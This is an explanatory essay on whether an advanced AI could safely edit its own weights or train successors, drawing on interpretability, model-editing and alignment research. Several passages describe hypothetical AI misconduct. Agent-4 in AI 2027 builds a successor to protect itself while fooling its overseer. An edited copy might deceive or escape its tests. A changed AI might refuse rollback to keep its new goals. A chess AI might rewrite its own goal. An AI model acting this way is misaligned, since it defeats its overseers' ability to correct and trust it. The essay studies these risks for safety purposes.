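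In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then said that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Random directions, which have no known meaning, had to be injected at much greater strength, and the model detected them in nine of 100 trials.

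*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, grades noticing a disturbance and identifying it as separate skills. Noticing alone would be useful to a self-modifying system, since it would be reason enough to restore the old weights. But missing four disturbances in five makes it a poor safeguard. An injected concept is also a foreign signal in an otherwise intact network, whereas a bad edit could damage the circuits needed to notice the disturbance.

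The two most capable models that Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, which might suggest that the ability grows with general intelligence. Among the other models, however, the ability and general intelligence were not strongly related. How a model was trained after its initial training on text also made a large difference. Opus 4.1 came out in 2025 and the leading models are now much stronger, so 20 per cent is not a limit on what AI can do. But these results are not enough to forecast how far the ability will improve.

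Special training makes the reports more detailed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. They used an automated method to find directions in the signals of Llama-3.1-8B and label what each one responds to, such as city names. They then trained several models to produce each label from its direction, and tested them on 1,550 directions left out of the training. They also tested the models on whole signals, and on the difference between the signals for two prompts that differ in one respect. The score on these harder tests is 100 times the correlation between where the description implies a signal should be strong and where it is strong.

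| Model giving the explanation | Match with label | Whole signals | Differences between signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (explaining itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| None (copies the label of the most similar known direction) | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a model almost nine times its size did, so greater ability did not make up for unfamiliar internals. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model of similar design, explained Llama-3.1-8B just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal signals. Part of the advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues first trained a converter between the signals of the 70-billion-weight model and those of Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the larger model's match with the labels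 from 63.9 to the 74.1 in the table.

This is encouraging for a self-modifier that keeps its old version. After a moderate edit, the two versions' internals would still be similar, and the old version could probably describe the new version's internals about as well as the new version could. If the edit had damaged the new version's judgement, the old version would describe them more accurately.

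The descriptions are still vague. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a score of 49.7 means that a description accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a whole signal. The share is only about a tenth for differences between signals, which is the test of the three that comes closest to tracing the effect of a change. A description such as "city names" also leaves out what the rest of the network does with the signal. Li and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment by training models to predict how swapping one internal signal for another would change the output. There too, a model predicted the changes in its own output better than other models did.

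*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked models about changes to their weights, which neither of the previous experiments did. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 slightly different versions of a model, each with a rank-one LoRA correction that taught it a hidden interest. One version, for example, brought basketball into its answers only when the user's message began with a particular code. They used 4,660 of the versions to train an adapter, a second LoRA correction that makes the model name the topic it was trained on. They then attached the adapter to the remaining 100 and had another AI score the answers from 1 to 5.

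When asked the question, the models averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter had no access to the secret codes, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible space in the message, a kind of trigger not used in its training. So the models had reported a property of their weights that was not evident from their ordinary behaviour. In a second task, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 invented news stories about one event, and a separate adapter learned to supply the missing headline.

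Each adapter could answer only one question and was almost useless on the other's task. More importantly, the adapters learned to report what a change was meant to teach, and no one tested whether they could report what it had broken. In principle, an agent could use the same method to predict side effects. It could make thousands of edits to copies of itself, measure the damage from each one, and train an adapter to predict the damage from the weights alone. This would be the protein-folding proposal on a small scale. It would work best for the kinds of damage the agent had thought to measure.

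### Worst cases and self-simulation

A superintelligence could presumably do much better than these adapters, but some problems are hard for any algorithm. For example, a network with true-or-false inputs could have neurons that check whether the inputs satisfy a long logical formula, and an edited part that affects the output only when they do. To know whether the edit ever changes an output, an agent would have to know whether any combination of inputs satisfies the formula. With 300 inputs, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Some methods avoid trying them all, but no known method solves every problem of this type in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

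Finding circuits is similarly hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalised many versions of the search, such as finding the smallest part of a network that is enough to produce a behaviour. They proved that many of these versions are intractable even for simple layered networks, and often remain intractable when an approximate answer would do. Some less ambitious searches are tractable.

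These results concern the worst case, but an agent only has to understand its own network. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also intractable in the worst case, at least in standard simplified models, yet AI predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well because evolution avoided the hard cases. The recognisable features and circuits that researchers have found in neural networks suggest that training often avoids hard cases too. However, those were the easiest parts to recognise, so they may give too favourable an impression of the rest.

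Interactions are a more practical obstacle, because terms that seem unimportant separately can matter together. With 10,000 terms, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, there are about 50 million pairs to examine and 167 billion groups of three. A participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded from this kind of complexity that verifying that a change preserves an important property, such as the agent's values, would probably take work on the scale of the weights.

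That is too pessimistic for some changes. If an agent replaces a circuit with another that gives the same output for every input, it can verify the replacement by comparing only the two circuits, however complicated the rest of the network is. Faster matrix multiplication is a change of this type, apart from small rounding errors, and the same participant expected such changes to be the safest self-improvements. A change that improves the agent's judgement has to alter some outputs, so the agent would also need to check every part of the network that uses them.

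Self-reference also limits how well an agent can predict itself. No agent can work out its answer to every yes-or-no question before giving it, because we could instruct it to predict its answer and then give the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. An exact simulation of itself would also have to include the simulation, and so on without end. An agent therefore cannot foresee everything it will think by simulating itself in full, faster than it runs.

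This matters little for editing, because an agent can study a stored copy. The copy's weights stay fixed, and the agent can run it on a question, pause it after any layer, change one number and run it again. If recording every signal makes the copy 100 times slower, an answer that normally takes one second still takes less than two minutes. Many instances of the agent could each study a different part, as teams of engineers do with an airliner that no single engineer understands completely.

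An agent with a stored copy still has to choose which questions to ask it. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. The agent has to generalise from those it tries, and knowing the mechanism helps most with this. Gao and colleagues used their knowledge of how their bracket circuit worked to find a list it would get wrong, without searching through every possible list.

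### From understanding to improvement

A superintelligence that understood its weights perfectly would still have no spare directions in a full layer. But it could foresee that adding a new ability there would interfere with an existing one, and either add a neuron or decide that the new ability was worth more than the one it would lose.

A good predictor would also help with design, because the agent could use it to screen many candidate edits. Suppose the edits' true benefits follow a bell curve and the predictions correlate with them at 0.8. The best-looking edit out of a million would then be, on average, about 3.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. But if a typical edit is five standard deviations worse than no edit, even the best-looking one would do harm on average. Screening is not enough when nearly all the candidates are bad, so the agent also needs a way to propose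 promising ones. It can do this if it knows what a circuit is for, as with the addition circuit.

For a superintelligence, premise 4 is therefore doubtful. None of the limits prevents an agent from learning enough about its own weights to foresee and repair most of the damage from an edit. Today's models are only weak evidence that an agent would learn this much, because each of their successes covers a narrow part of what it would need. The view in *If Anyone Builds It* is a reasonable expectation about very capable systems, and it rests mostly on what people have learned so far about small networks.

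An agent with this understanding might still seldom use it to edit its weights. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion granted that editing by prediction was possible but doubted that it would take less computation than fine-tuning or giving the model better tools. In AI research, methods that use large amounts of computation have so far usually overtaken those that rely on careful insight into a task. If that continues, a superintelligence would leave most changes to training and use its understanding to inspect the results, much as Goel and colleagues used their adapters.

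## Whether it would train a successor instead of editing itself

Premise 3 is that a superintelligence would still be a learned network and would improve itself by altering that network. The second half is doubtful if most improvements come from training, because a training run can produce a separate network. OpenAI made GPT-3 by training a larger network from random weights, which left GPT-2 unchanged. If a superintelligence did the same, the experiments with ROME and AlphaEdit would be evidence about an operation it rarely used.

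### Patching a program or compiling a new one

The essay that opened the 2023 LessWrong discussion argues for this view from how networks are made. Training finds a network's weights by search, so the result has no tidy parts for an engineer to improve one at a time. An AI could still speed up progress by helping to design and train a better model, but each new model might cost tens of millions to billions of dollars, which the author expected to slow self-improvement. The author also thought AI would probably become dangerous well before any AI could take its own network apart.

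One participant replied that weights are like compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer produces from a programmer's source code. Programmers usually improve a program by changing the source code and compiling it again, and seldom edit the compiled code directly. For a neural network, the equivalent of source code is the code that defines the network, collects its training data, trains it and deploys it. An AI can improve that code without knowing what any of its weights do.

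A compiler reliably produces a program that does what the source code specifies, but training code mostly specifies how to score a network, and what the network learns from the scoring is partly unpredictable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the company. A fresh run leaves the old model undamaged but may not produce the model the developer wanted.

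### Drexler's case against self-modifying agents

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that strongly self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value" as AI development becomes automated, even once developers can build them. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing tests, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. A system can also develop a new ability and put it in a different system without changing itself.

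This argument is partly about what people would choose to build. People who want a translation or an aircraft design can get it without a self-modifying agent, but an agent with its own aims may want to become more capable even if nobody needs it to. Drexler expects that someone will eventually build a general-purpose agent unless others actively prevent it.

The engineering part of the argument applies to such an agent too. A developer can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train one improved version, test it and distribute it. If an agent ran as 100,000 copies and each copy edited its own weights, the copies would soon become different networks, and an edit devised by one might not suit the others. The agent would usually do better to pool what the copies had learned and train a single new version.

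### How companies build successors now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point, but its Claude models do much of the work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the productivity gain.

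Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI, while the program still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. When an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. An AI can check this kind of work by running the program again, but there is no such simple test for an edit meant to improve general reasoning.

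The models are less good at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A judge model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

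OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar account. OpenAI reports that it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention at least once, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up. OpenAI states that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should aim to build AI that does research with people rather than AI that improves itself alone.

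Both companies are improving AI by writing code and running experiments, which fits the successor view. But today's models do not understand their weights well enough to improve themselves by editing them, so this does not show what an agent with that understanding would choose.

### What each route costs and risks

An agent could become more capable in at least five ways. The ratings below are rough judgements for an agent that only partly understands its own weights.

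| Route | Cost | Risk to competence | Risk of goal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | Very low | Grows with the number and size of edits | Low for a small edit |
| Continued training | Low to high | Depends on the examples and the amount of change | Moderate to high |
| Distillation into another network | High | The new network may be weaker | Moderate |
| Fresh training run | Very high | The run may fail | High |
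| Changing the code around the model | Usually low | Low, and easy to reverse | Low |

Training a new model takes far more computation than editing an existing one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. An edit that runs the same model forwards and backwards over 10,000 tokens needs about 5 × 10¹⁴, less than a billionth as many. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens needs about 5 × 10¹⁷.

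Training a successor from scratch costs more than editing but does not put the agent's existing abilities at risk. If each run costs C and produces a better model with probability p, the agent should expect to spend C/p to get one. If p is one in four, it would need four runs on average, and it could use its undamaged abilities to work out why the earlier runs had failed. An agent that edited a copy of itself would have the same protection, because it would also keep the original.

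By training a successor from scratch, an agent could also change the network's design. The sparse networks that Gao and colleagues built are easier to analyze than ordinary ones, and an agent could train a successor of that kind without converting its own weights. If it had enough computing power, it could use one large training run to make later edits safer.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. A student that only imitates its teacher usually won't become much more capable than the teacher. But an agent could spend an hour on each question and train the student to give the resulting answer in a second. The agent could then repeat the process with the student as the new teacher.

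Many successors are made partly by modifying an older network. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through much more training. Today's reasoning models are also pretrained networks that developers have trained further. Building a successor can therefore cause side effects even if nobody edits a weight by hand. The developer can limit the harm by going back to an earlier stage and trying again.

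Changing the code around the model doesn't change its weights, but Salib points out that related methods may still affect its goals. An agent could make millions of identical copies of itself, but large groups such as companies and governments often act in ways that don't match their members' goals. It could also build faster hardware. If it thought thousands of times faster, the outside world would seem very slow, which might change its priorities. These risks seem smaller than those of training, because the agent at least starts with the same weights.

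### Why copying the objective does not copy the goal

Salib argues that an AI deciding whether to build a more capable successor has the same problem as people building AI. The old system survives the training run, but must then coexist with a more powerful system whose goals may differ from its own.

An AI that trains a successor with a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training, might still create a competitor. The AI can copy this formula because, unlike a person's original goal, it was written down as code. Suppose a paper-clip AI's formula counts only the clips made by the system being trained. A successor trained with the same formula would gain nothing from its maker's clips, and the two would compete for metal. Salib expects most objective functions to be like this, because an AI would learn little from a score that rose whenever anyone in the world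 made a clip.

The first AI could avoid this competition by having both systems share a single score, but it may not care about the score at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned a high score, so an AI that scored well by bending metal into clips may come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor, trained with the same formula, may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score higher, but the first AI wants metal to be bent, so it would regard a successor that used all the metal for casting as a disaster.

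Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave us desires for things like food and sex, and we kept those desires after learning where they came from. He also describes an experiment with an AI rewarded for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

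This kind of error, called goal misgeneralisation, may be common. Salib notes that many possible goals earn the same rewards during training, and that simple goals are easier to plan around. For example, someone deciding what to do in the morning can reason about food much more easily than about how many descendants they will have. Two systems could end up with different goals even if a developer gave them identical formulas, because each system's goals depend on what it learned and are spread across its weights.

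If the paper-clip AI trained itself further with the same formula, it could become a casting enthusiast, just as a separate successor could. Salib therefore expects a capable AI to delay improvement until it can control the improved system's goals, unless it becomes able to improve itself before it recognises the danger.

The strength of this reason to hold back depends on the stakes. Suppose that a successor could achieve ten times as much as the agent, with an 80 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If the agent's own achievements are worth 1 and a successor with different goals would do harm worth L, building the successor has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L, which is greater than 1 if L is less than 35. The agent should therefore usually go ahead if it would lose little from a successor with different goals, but not if it expects such a successor to destroy everything it values.

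Salib also assumes that the agent cannot read goals from weights. He accepts that an AI could bind a successor to its real goals if it could fully interpret the weights. A superintelligence that understood its own weights well enough to edit itself safely might therefore also be able to build a safe successor. Self-editing and training a successor are both riskiest for an agent that can improve AI but cannot yet interpret it.

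### Ways of passing goals on

An agent that cannot describe its goals could try to pass them on through its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent.

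The mathematics of training helps to explain this strange result. Suppose that the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is a small change. Let J record how strongly each output on the training examples depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step that brings the outputs closer together changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by dᵀ:

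dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

The result is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative. A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher along d, whatever subject the examples cover. Because the weights affect many abilities at once, a student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers can acquire its preference for owls.

This could help an agent give its goals to a successor without describing them. But the agent would also pass on faults it had not noticed, and removing suspicious examples from the training data might not stop this. The effect also depends on the two networks starting from the same or very similar weights. It mostly disappeared when Cloud, Le and colleagues used different base models, so an agent could not rely on it when training a successor with a new design.

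The agent could instead judge the successor's behaviour during training and reward what it approves of. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tries to align Agent-4 in roughly this way. It fails because Agent-3 cannot reliably tell real success from apparent success, and because the decision-makers are unwilling to give up enough performance for safety. Agent-4 also gets better at looking good to Agent-3 as it becomes more capable.

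Pachocki describes a related weakness in current methods. Developers can use carefully chosen data to make a model think in ways that seem well-intentioned, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to distort that thinking to justify whatever achieves the task. This side effect of training may leave the model's abilities intact or even accompany an improvement in them, so a developer who watched only for lost abilities would miss it.

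Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and does not know which of them are its real goals. It avoids having to describe those goals when it designs Agent-5 by building it around a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaving the details for later. The paper-clip AI could use the same method. Its successor would not need to value bending metal, as long as it protected and helped an AI that did.

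This plan works only if Agent-4 continues to exist, which gives it a reason to build a separate system. If it changed itself instead, its goals might change too, and there would be no original left for the new version to serve. The instruction could still go wrong, because a successor might keep Agent-4 safe by locking it away. Agent-4 also has to get the goal into Agent-5's design. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work on the problem at about 60 times human speed, and it comes to understand its own circuits. The forecast describes a possible solution, but it assumes that the hardest part of the research succeeds.

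AI systems have begun to do research of this kind. Anthropic reports an April 2026 project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, the same problem an agent would have with its successor. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

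The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The test also had correct answers to compare against, whereas an agent that does not know exactly what it wants has none for its successor's goals.

Even a small chance of failure matters over many generations. If each successor has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its maker's goals, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten successors keep them is only about 60 per cent. Anthropic raises a similar concern that the rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. The original agent could inspect every generation if it still existed, but it might understand the tenth no better than Agent-3 understands Agent-4.

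Premise 3 is therefore probably wrong about where the largest gains in ability would come from. But an agent that cannot be sure what a successor would want has a reason to prefer small changes to itself. It would need many of them to gain as much as it could from one successor, and the risks would add up. If each edit had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing its goals, 20 edits would have an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The edits could also make the agent less competent, a risk it would avoid by training a separate successor.

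## Whether tests, copies and backups would catch the damage

An agent that edits its weights can keep its present abilities by working on a copy, just as an agent that trains a successor keeps its own. A neural network is stored as a file of numbers, so the agent can duplicate the file, change the duplicate, test it, and delete it if the results are bad. Researchers already work this way. Yang and colleagues started each of their single edits from the original weights, so when a model collapsed, they lost only the time spent making it. Copies make damage easy to undo, so premise 4 depends mainly on whether a superintelligence would find the damage before relying on the edited copy.

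### Who decides whether to go back

Readers objected to Salib's argument that an AI would not want to improve itself. One suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps, check after each step that its values were intact, and return to a backup if they were not. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it would not go back. Salib also doubted that an AI could predict such a shift just before it happened and stop, unless it could interpret its own weights well enough to monitor the ones that mattered.

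Salib's reply assumes that the changed version controls the backup, which is true if the agent edits itself in place. But the original could instead keep running, test the copy on a separate machine, and make the decision itself. The copy's wishes would then matter only if it could deceive the original or escape from the test. The reply is stronger once the original has handed over control, because a change of goals may appear only later. The original could stay on as an overseer, but of a more capable system.

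The reply is much weaker for loss of competence, because a version that keeps its old aims still has reason to return to the earlier version. Anand's experiment suggests that an edit could damage the judgement the system would use to notice the problem, but this difficulty disappears if the undamaged original marks the tests.

Another reader compared self-modification to what people already do with medication, meditation and practice. A human mind running on a computer would probably accept faster processors without much worry, and then perhaps a built-in calculator. It could use its added ability to check deeper changes before making them. Salib agreed that some changes are safer than others, but thought the safer ones were less likely to bring very large gains.

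### What a clean set of tests allows

Suppose an agent gives an edited copy 10,000 independent tasks and the copy passes them all. If the copy's true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The agent can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but these tests cannot establish that it is.

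A failure rate this low can still matter over a long series of modifications. If each of 1,000 successive modifications added a failure rate of 0.0003, the final version would fail on 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1,000 of its tasks, or about 26 per cent. For the total to stay within 1 per cent, each modification could add only about 0.00001. Establishing this would take about 300,000 tests without a failure for one modification, and 300 million for all 1,000.

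However, an agent that repeated its full set of tests after every change would notice the damage long before the total reached 26 per cent, or about 2,600 failures in every 10,000 tasks. Failures could build up unnoticed if the agent tested only the part it had just changed, for example by checking its arithmetic after one edit and its memory after the next, without ever retesting arithmetic. They could also build up if it compared each version only with the one before and accepted small losses. Comparing every version with the original prevents this second kind of decline, which researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call "bio-creep".

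Repeated testing doesn't help if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If each modification, once in use, had a 0.0003 chance of making the agent do something irreversible, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications would again be about 26 per cent.

### An error budget for many changes

An agent can also limit the total risk by demanding stronger evidence as it makes more changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this, adapted from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for a complicated learning system, so the new procedure uses a statistical test instead. The agent freezes a changed copy, compares it with the current version on fresh tasks, and adopts the copy only if the evidence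 of improvement is strong enough.

The agent first chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. On its k-th attempt, it may then run an error risk of

δ / (k(k + 1))

If δ is 5 per cent, this comes to one in 40 on the first attempt, one in 120 on the second and about one in 20 million on the thousandth. These risks never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many attempts the agent makes.

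Stricter tests need more evidence. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to use

n > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

tasks, where μ is the true improvement in the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1), α is the error risk for this attempt, and β is the chance of rejecting a real improvement. For an improvement of two percentage points and a β of 10 per cent, the agent needs about 59,000 tasks on the first attempt and 158,000 on the thousandth. Making many changes is thus fairly affordable, but detecting small improvements is not. An improvement of 0.2 points would need 100 times as many tasks.

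Without a strict test, mistakes are common. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues had a program repeatedly adjust a method for calculating areas under curves and adopt any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5 per cent of runs, each 40 rounds long, the program adopted at least one change that either made no difference or made the method worse.

The guarantee covers only the average score on tasks chosen in advance, so a change could raise that average and also introduce a rare but disastrous failure. The procedure also requires that a changed copy cannot alter the tests, the marking or the record of how much of the error budget the agent has used, so an agent that wanted to improve the judgement it uses for marking would need some other reason to trust the change. Wu and colleagues note that restoring an old version does not recover the resources used or the opportunities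 missed in the meantime.

### Tests that look in the wrong place

These calculations assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of the situations that matter. In research on model editing, the standard test of locality was far from a fair sample. It measures whether an edited model still gives the same answers to randomly chosen questions unrelated to the edit.

In two examples that Yang and colleagues give from GPT-2 XL, an agent that relied on locality would have kept a ruined model and discarded a healthy one. The first edit used ROME to change the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score of 1, but its perplexity on ordinary text was 6,275 and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical sense, was only 55 per cent. The second edit moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. That model's locality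 score was 0, but its perplexity was only 68 and its PIQA accuracy was 71 per cent.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why locality can miss a collapse. It samples too few of the questions an edit might affect, and simple factual questions use only a small part of a language model's abilities. They recommend measuring perplexity instead. To test this, they damaged three models to varying degrees and found that the versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on other tasks. Fifty sentences were enough for a useful measurement, so an agent could check for collapse after every edit with very little computation.

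Perplexity would not reveal every kind of damage, since a model with emergent misalignment can still write fluently. Larger sets of tests can also miss damage. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents retrained models to correct bad behaviour and used tests to decide which methods worked. The paper warns that the retraining might have weakened important abilities that no test measured.

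A superintelligence would presumably think of more tests than these researchers did. It could also use its knowledge of the network to decide where to look, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket-counting circuit. But it would still have to guess which situations it will face, and some may arise only because the agent has changed. For example, a version that plans ten years ahead may face problems that never came up for one that planned a year ahead.

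### Checking the change before making it

Before fine-tuning, the agent could also inspect the training examples and reject any that looked harmful, but two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this would not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that training data with little effect by itself can have a hidden effect once other, clean data is added. The agent therefore has to test the model that results from all the data, rather than judge each set of examples separately and assume that the combination is safe. Even then, it may miss an effect that appears only in circumstances the tests leave out.

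*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will still behave well after one further training step. This is because networks that give identical answers can have different weights, and so can respond differently to the same update.

A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns the input unchanged both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no test of its answers can distinguish the two versions. But a small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. The same training step therefore changes the second version's answers about 50 times as much.

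Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved after a single harmless-looking update. They had trained these models to be fragile, so the experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces such models. An agent could also do more than test the model's answers before the update. In the two-weight example, it could read a and b, and in a real network it could apply the update to a copy and repeat the tests. The theorem does mean that a model that tests well before an update still needs testing afterwards.

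### Trusting a more capable version

Testing is hardest when the modification succeeds, because the new version may then do things that the old one cannot evaluate. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They call it Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who emphasised how hard it is to predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, according to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), so an agent that builds a smarter successor has to trust it on more general grounds.

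People have done this with machines that outperformed them at one task. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games. From this they could conclude that it was trying to win and searched effectively.

Improvement is relatively easy to check in chess because anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. If a new version of an agent beats the old one in 90 games out of 100, the old version can tell that the new one plays better without understanding its moves. Computer code that has to pass a set of tests can be checked in the same way, but a plan whose results will take decades to appear is harder to check. MIRI's research agenda contrasts a military drone that has to obey certain rules of engagement with an artificial general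 that has to run an entire war. Existing methods might verify that the drone keeps to its rules, but the general has far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody expected.

An agent could ask for a proof instead of a test, which would be especially useful if it planned an enormous number of changes. To have a 99 per cent chance of making a billion changes without a serious mistake, it would have to keep the risk of each to about one in 100 billion. Establishing this by testing would take about 300 billion clean tests per change, whereas a single proof can cover every possible input. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that systems able to modify themselves should require a proof for each modification, and argues that advances in program verification and language models make this more practical.

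To prove something, an agent must first state it exactly. It can state exactly that a new sorting routine puts every list in order, but nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that an agent still has good judgement.

A successor that itself relies on proofs raises a further logical difficulty. An agent cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true if both reason within the same consistent formal system and that system is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that its own proofs are all sound, or that those of a successor using the same system are. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

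The agent can still prove many things about a particular change, and it can choose changes that are easy to verify. Verification is harder across a long chain of successors. The first version cannot examine the design of the millionth, which may rest on principles it doesn't know, so it has to rely on every version in between to check the next one properly. An AI could trust its successors' reasoning without formal proofs, as people trust one another's, but this kind of trust falls far short of the certainty that a billion changes would require. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract trust.

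### Theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that, at every step, chooses both an action and the policy (a complete rule for selecting actions) that it will follow at the next step.

The main example is a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that gives full marks for anything. If the AI judges the future by the goals it will have then, it makes the replacement. If it judges the future by its present goals and foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, it declines. An AI may also damage itself by accident if it doesn't realise that its actions can alter it, because it sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same.

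Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its present goals. If a new policy would act worse by those goals in a situation that might really arise, adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, so the agent would not adopt it. Its next version is therefore just as good by the original goals, and the same argument applies to every version after that. However, the theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do, which is much of what premise 4 denies.

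Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly perfect. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and it counts a unit one step later as worth only g as much, where g is a discount factor below 1. The most it can ever expect is 1/(1 − g), which is 20 if g is 0.95. At the start, its choice may fall short of the best possible one by an error of up to e. They proved that by step t, the agent's expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as about

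min(e/g^(t−1), 1/(1 − g))

| Step | Largest loss, with e = 0.01 and g = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.12 |
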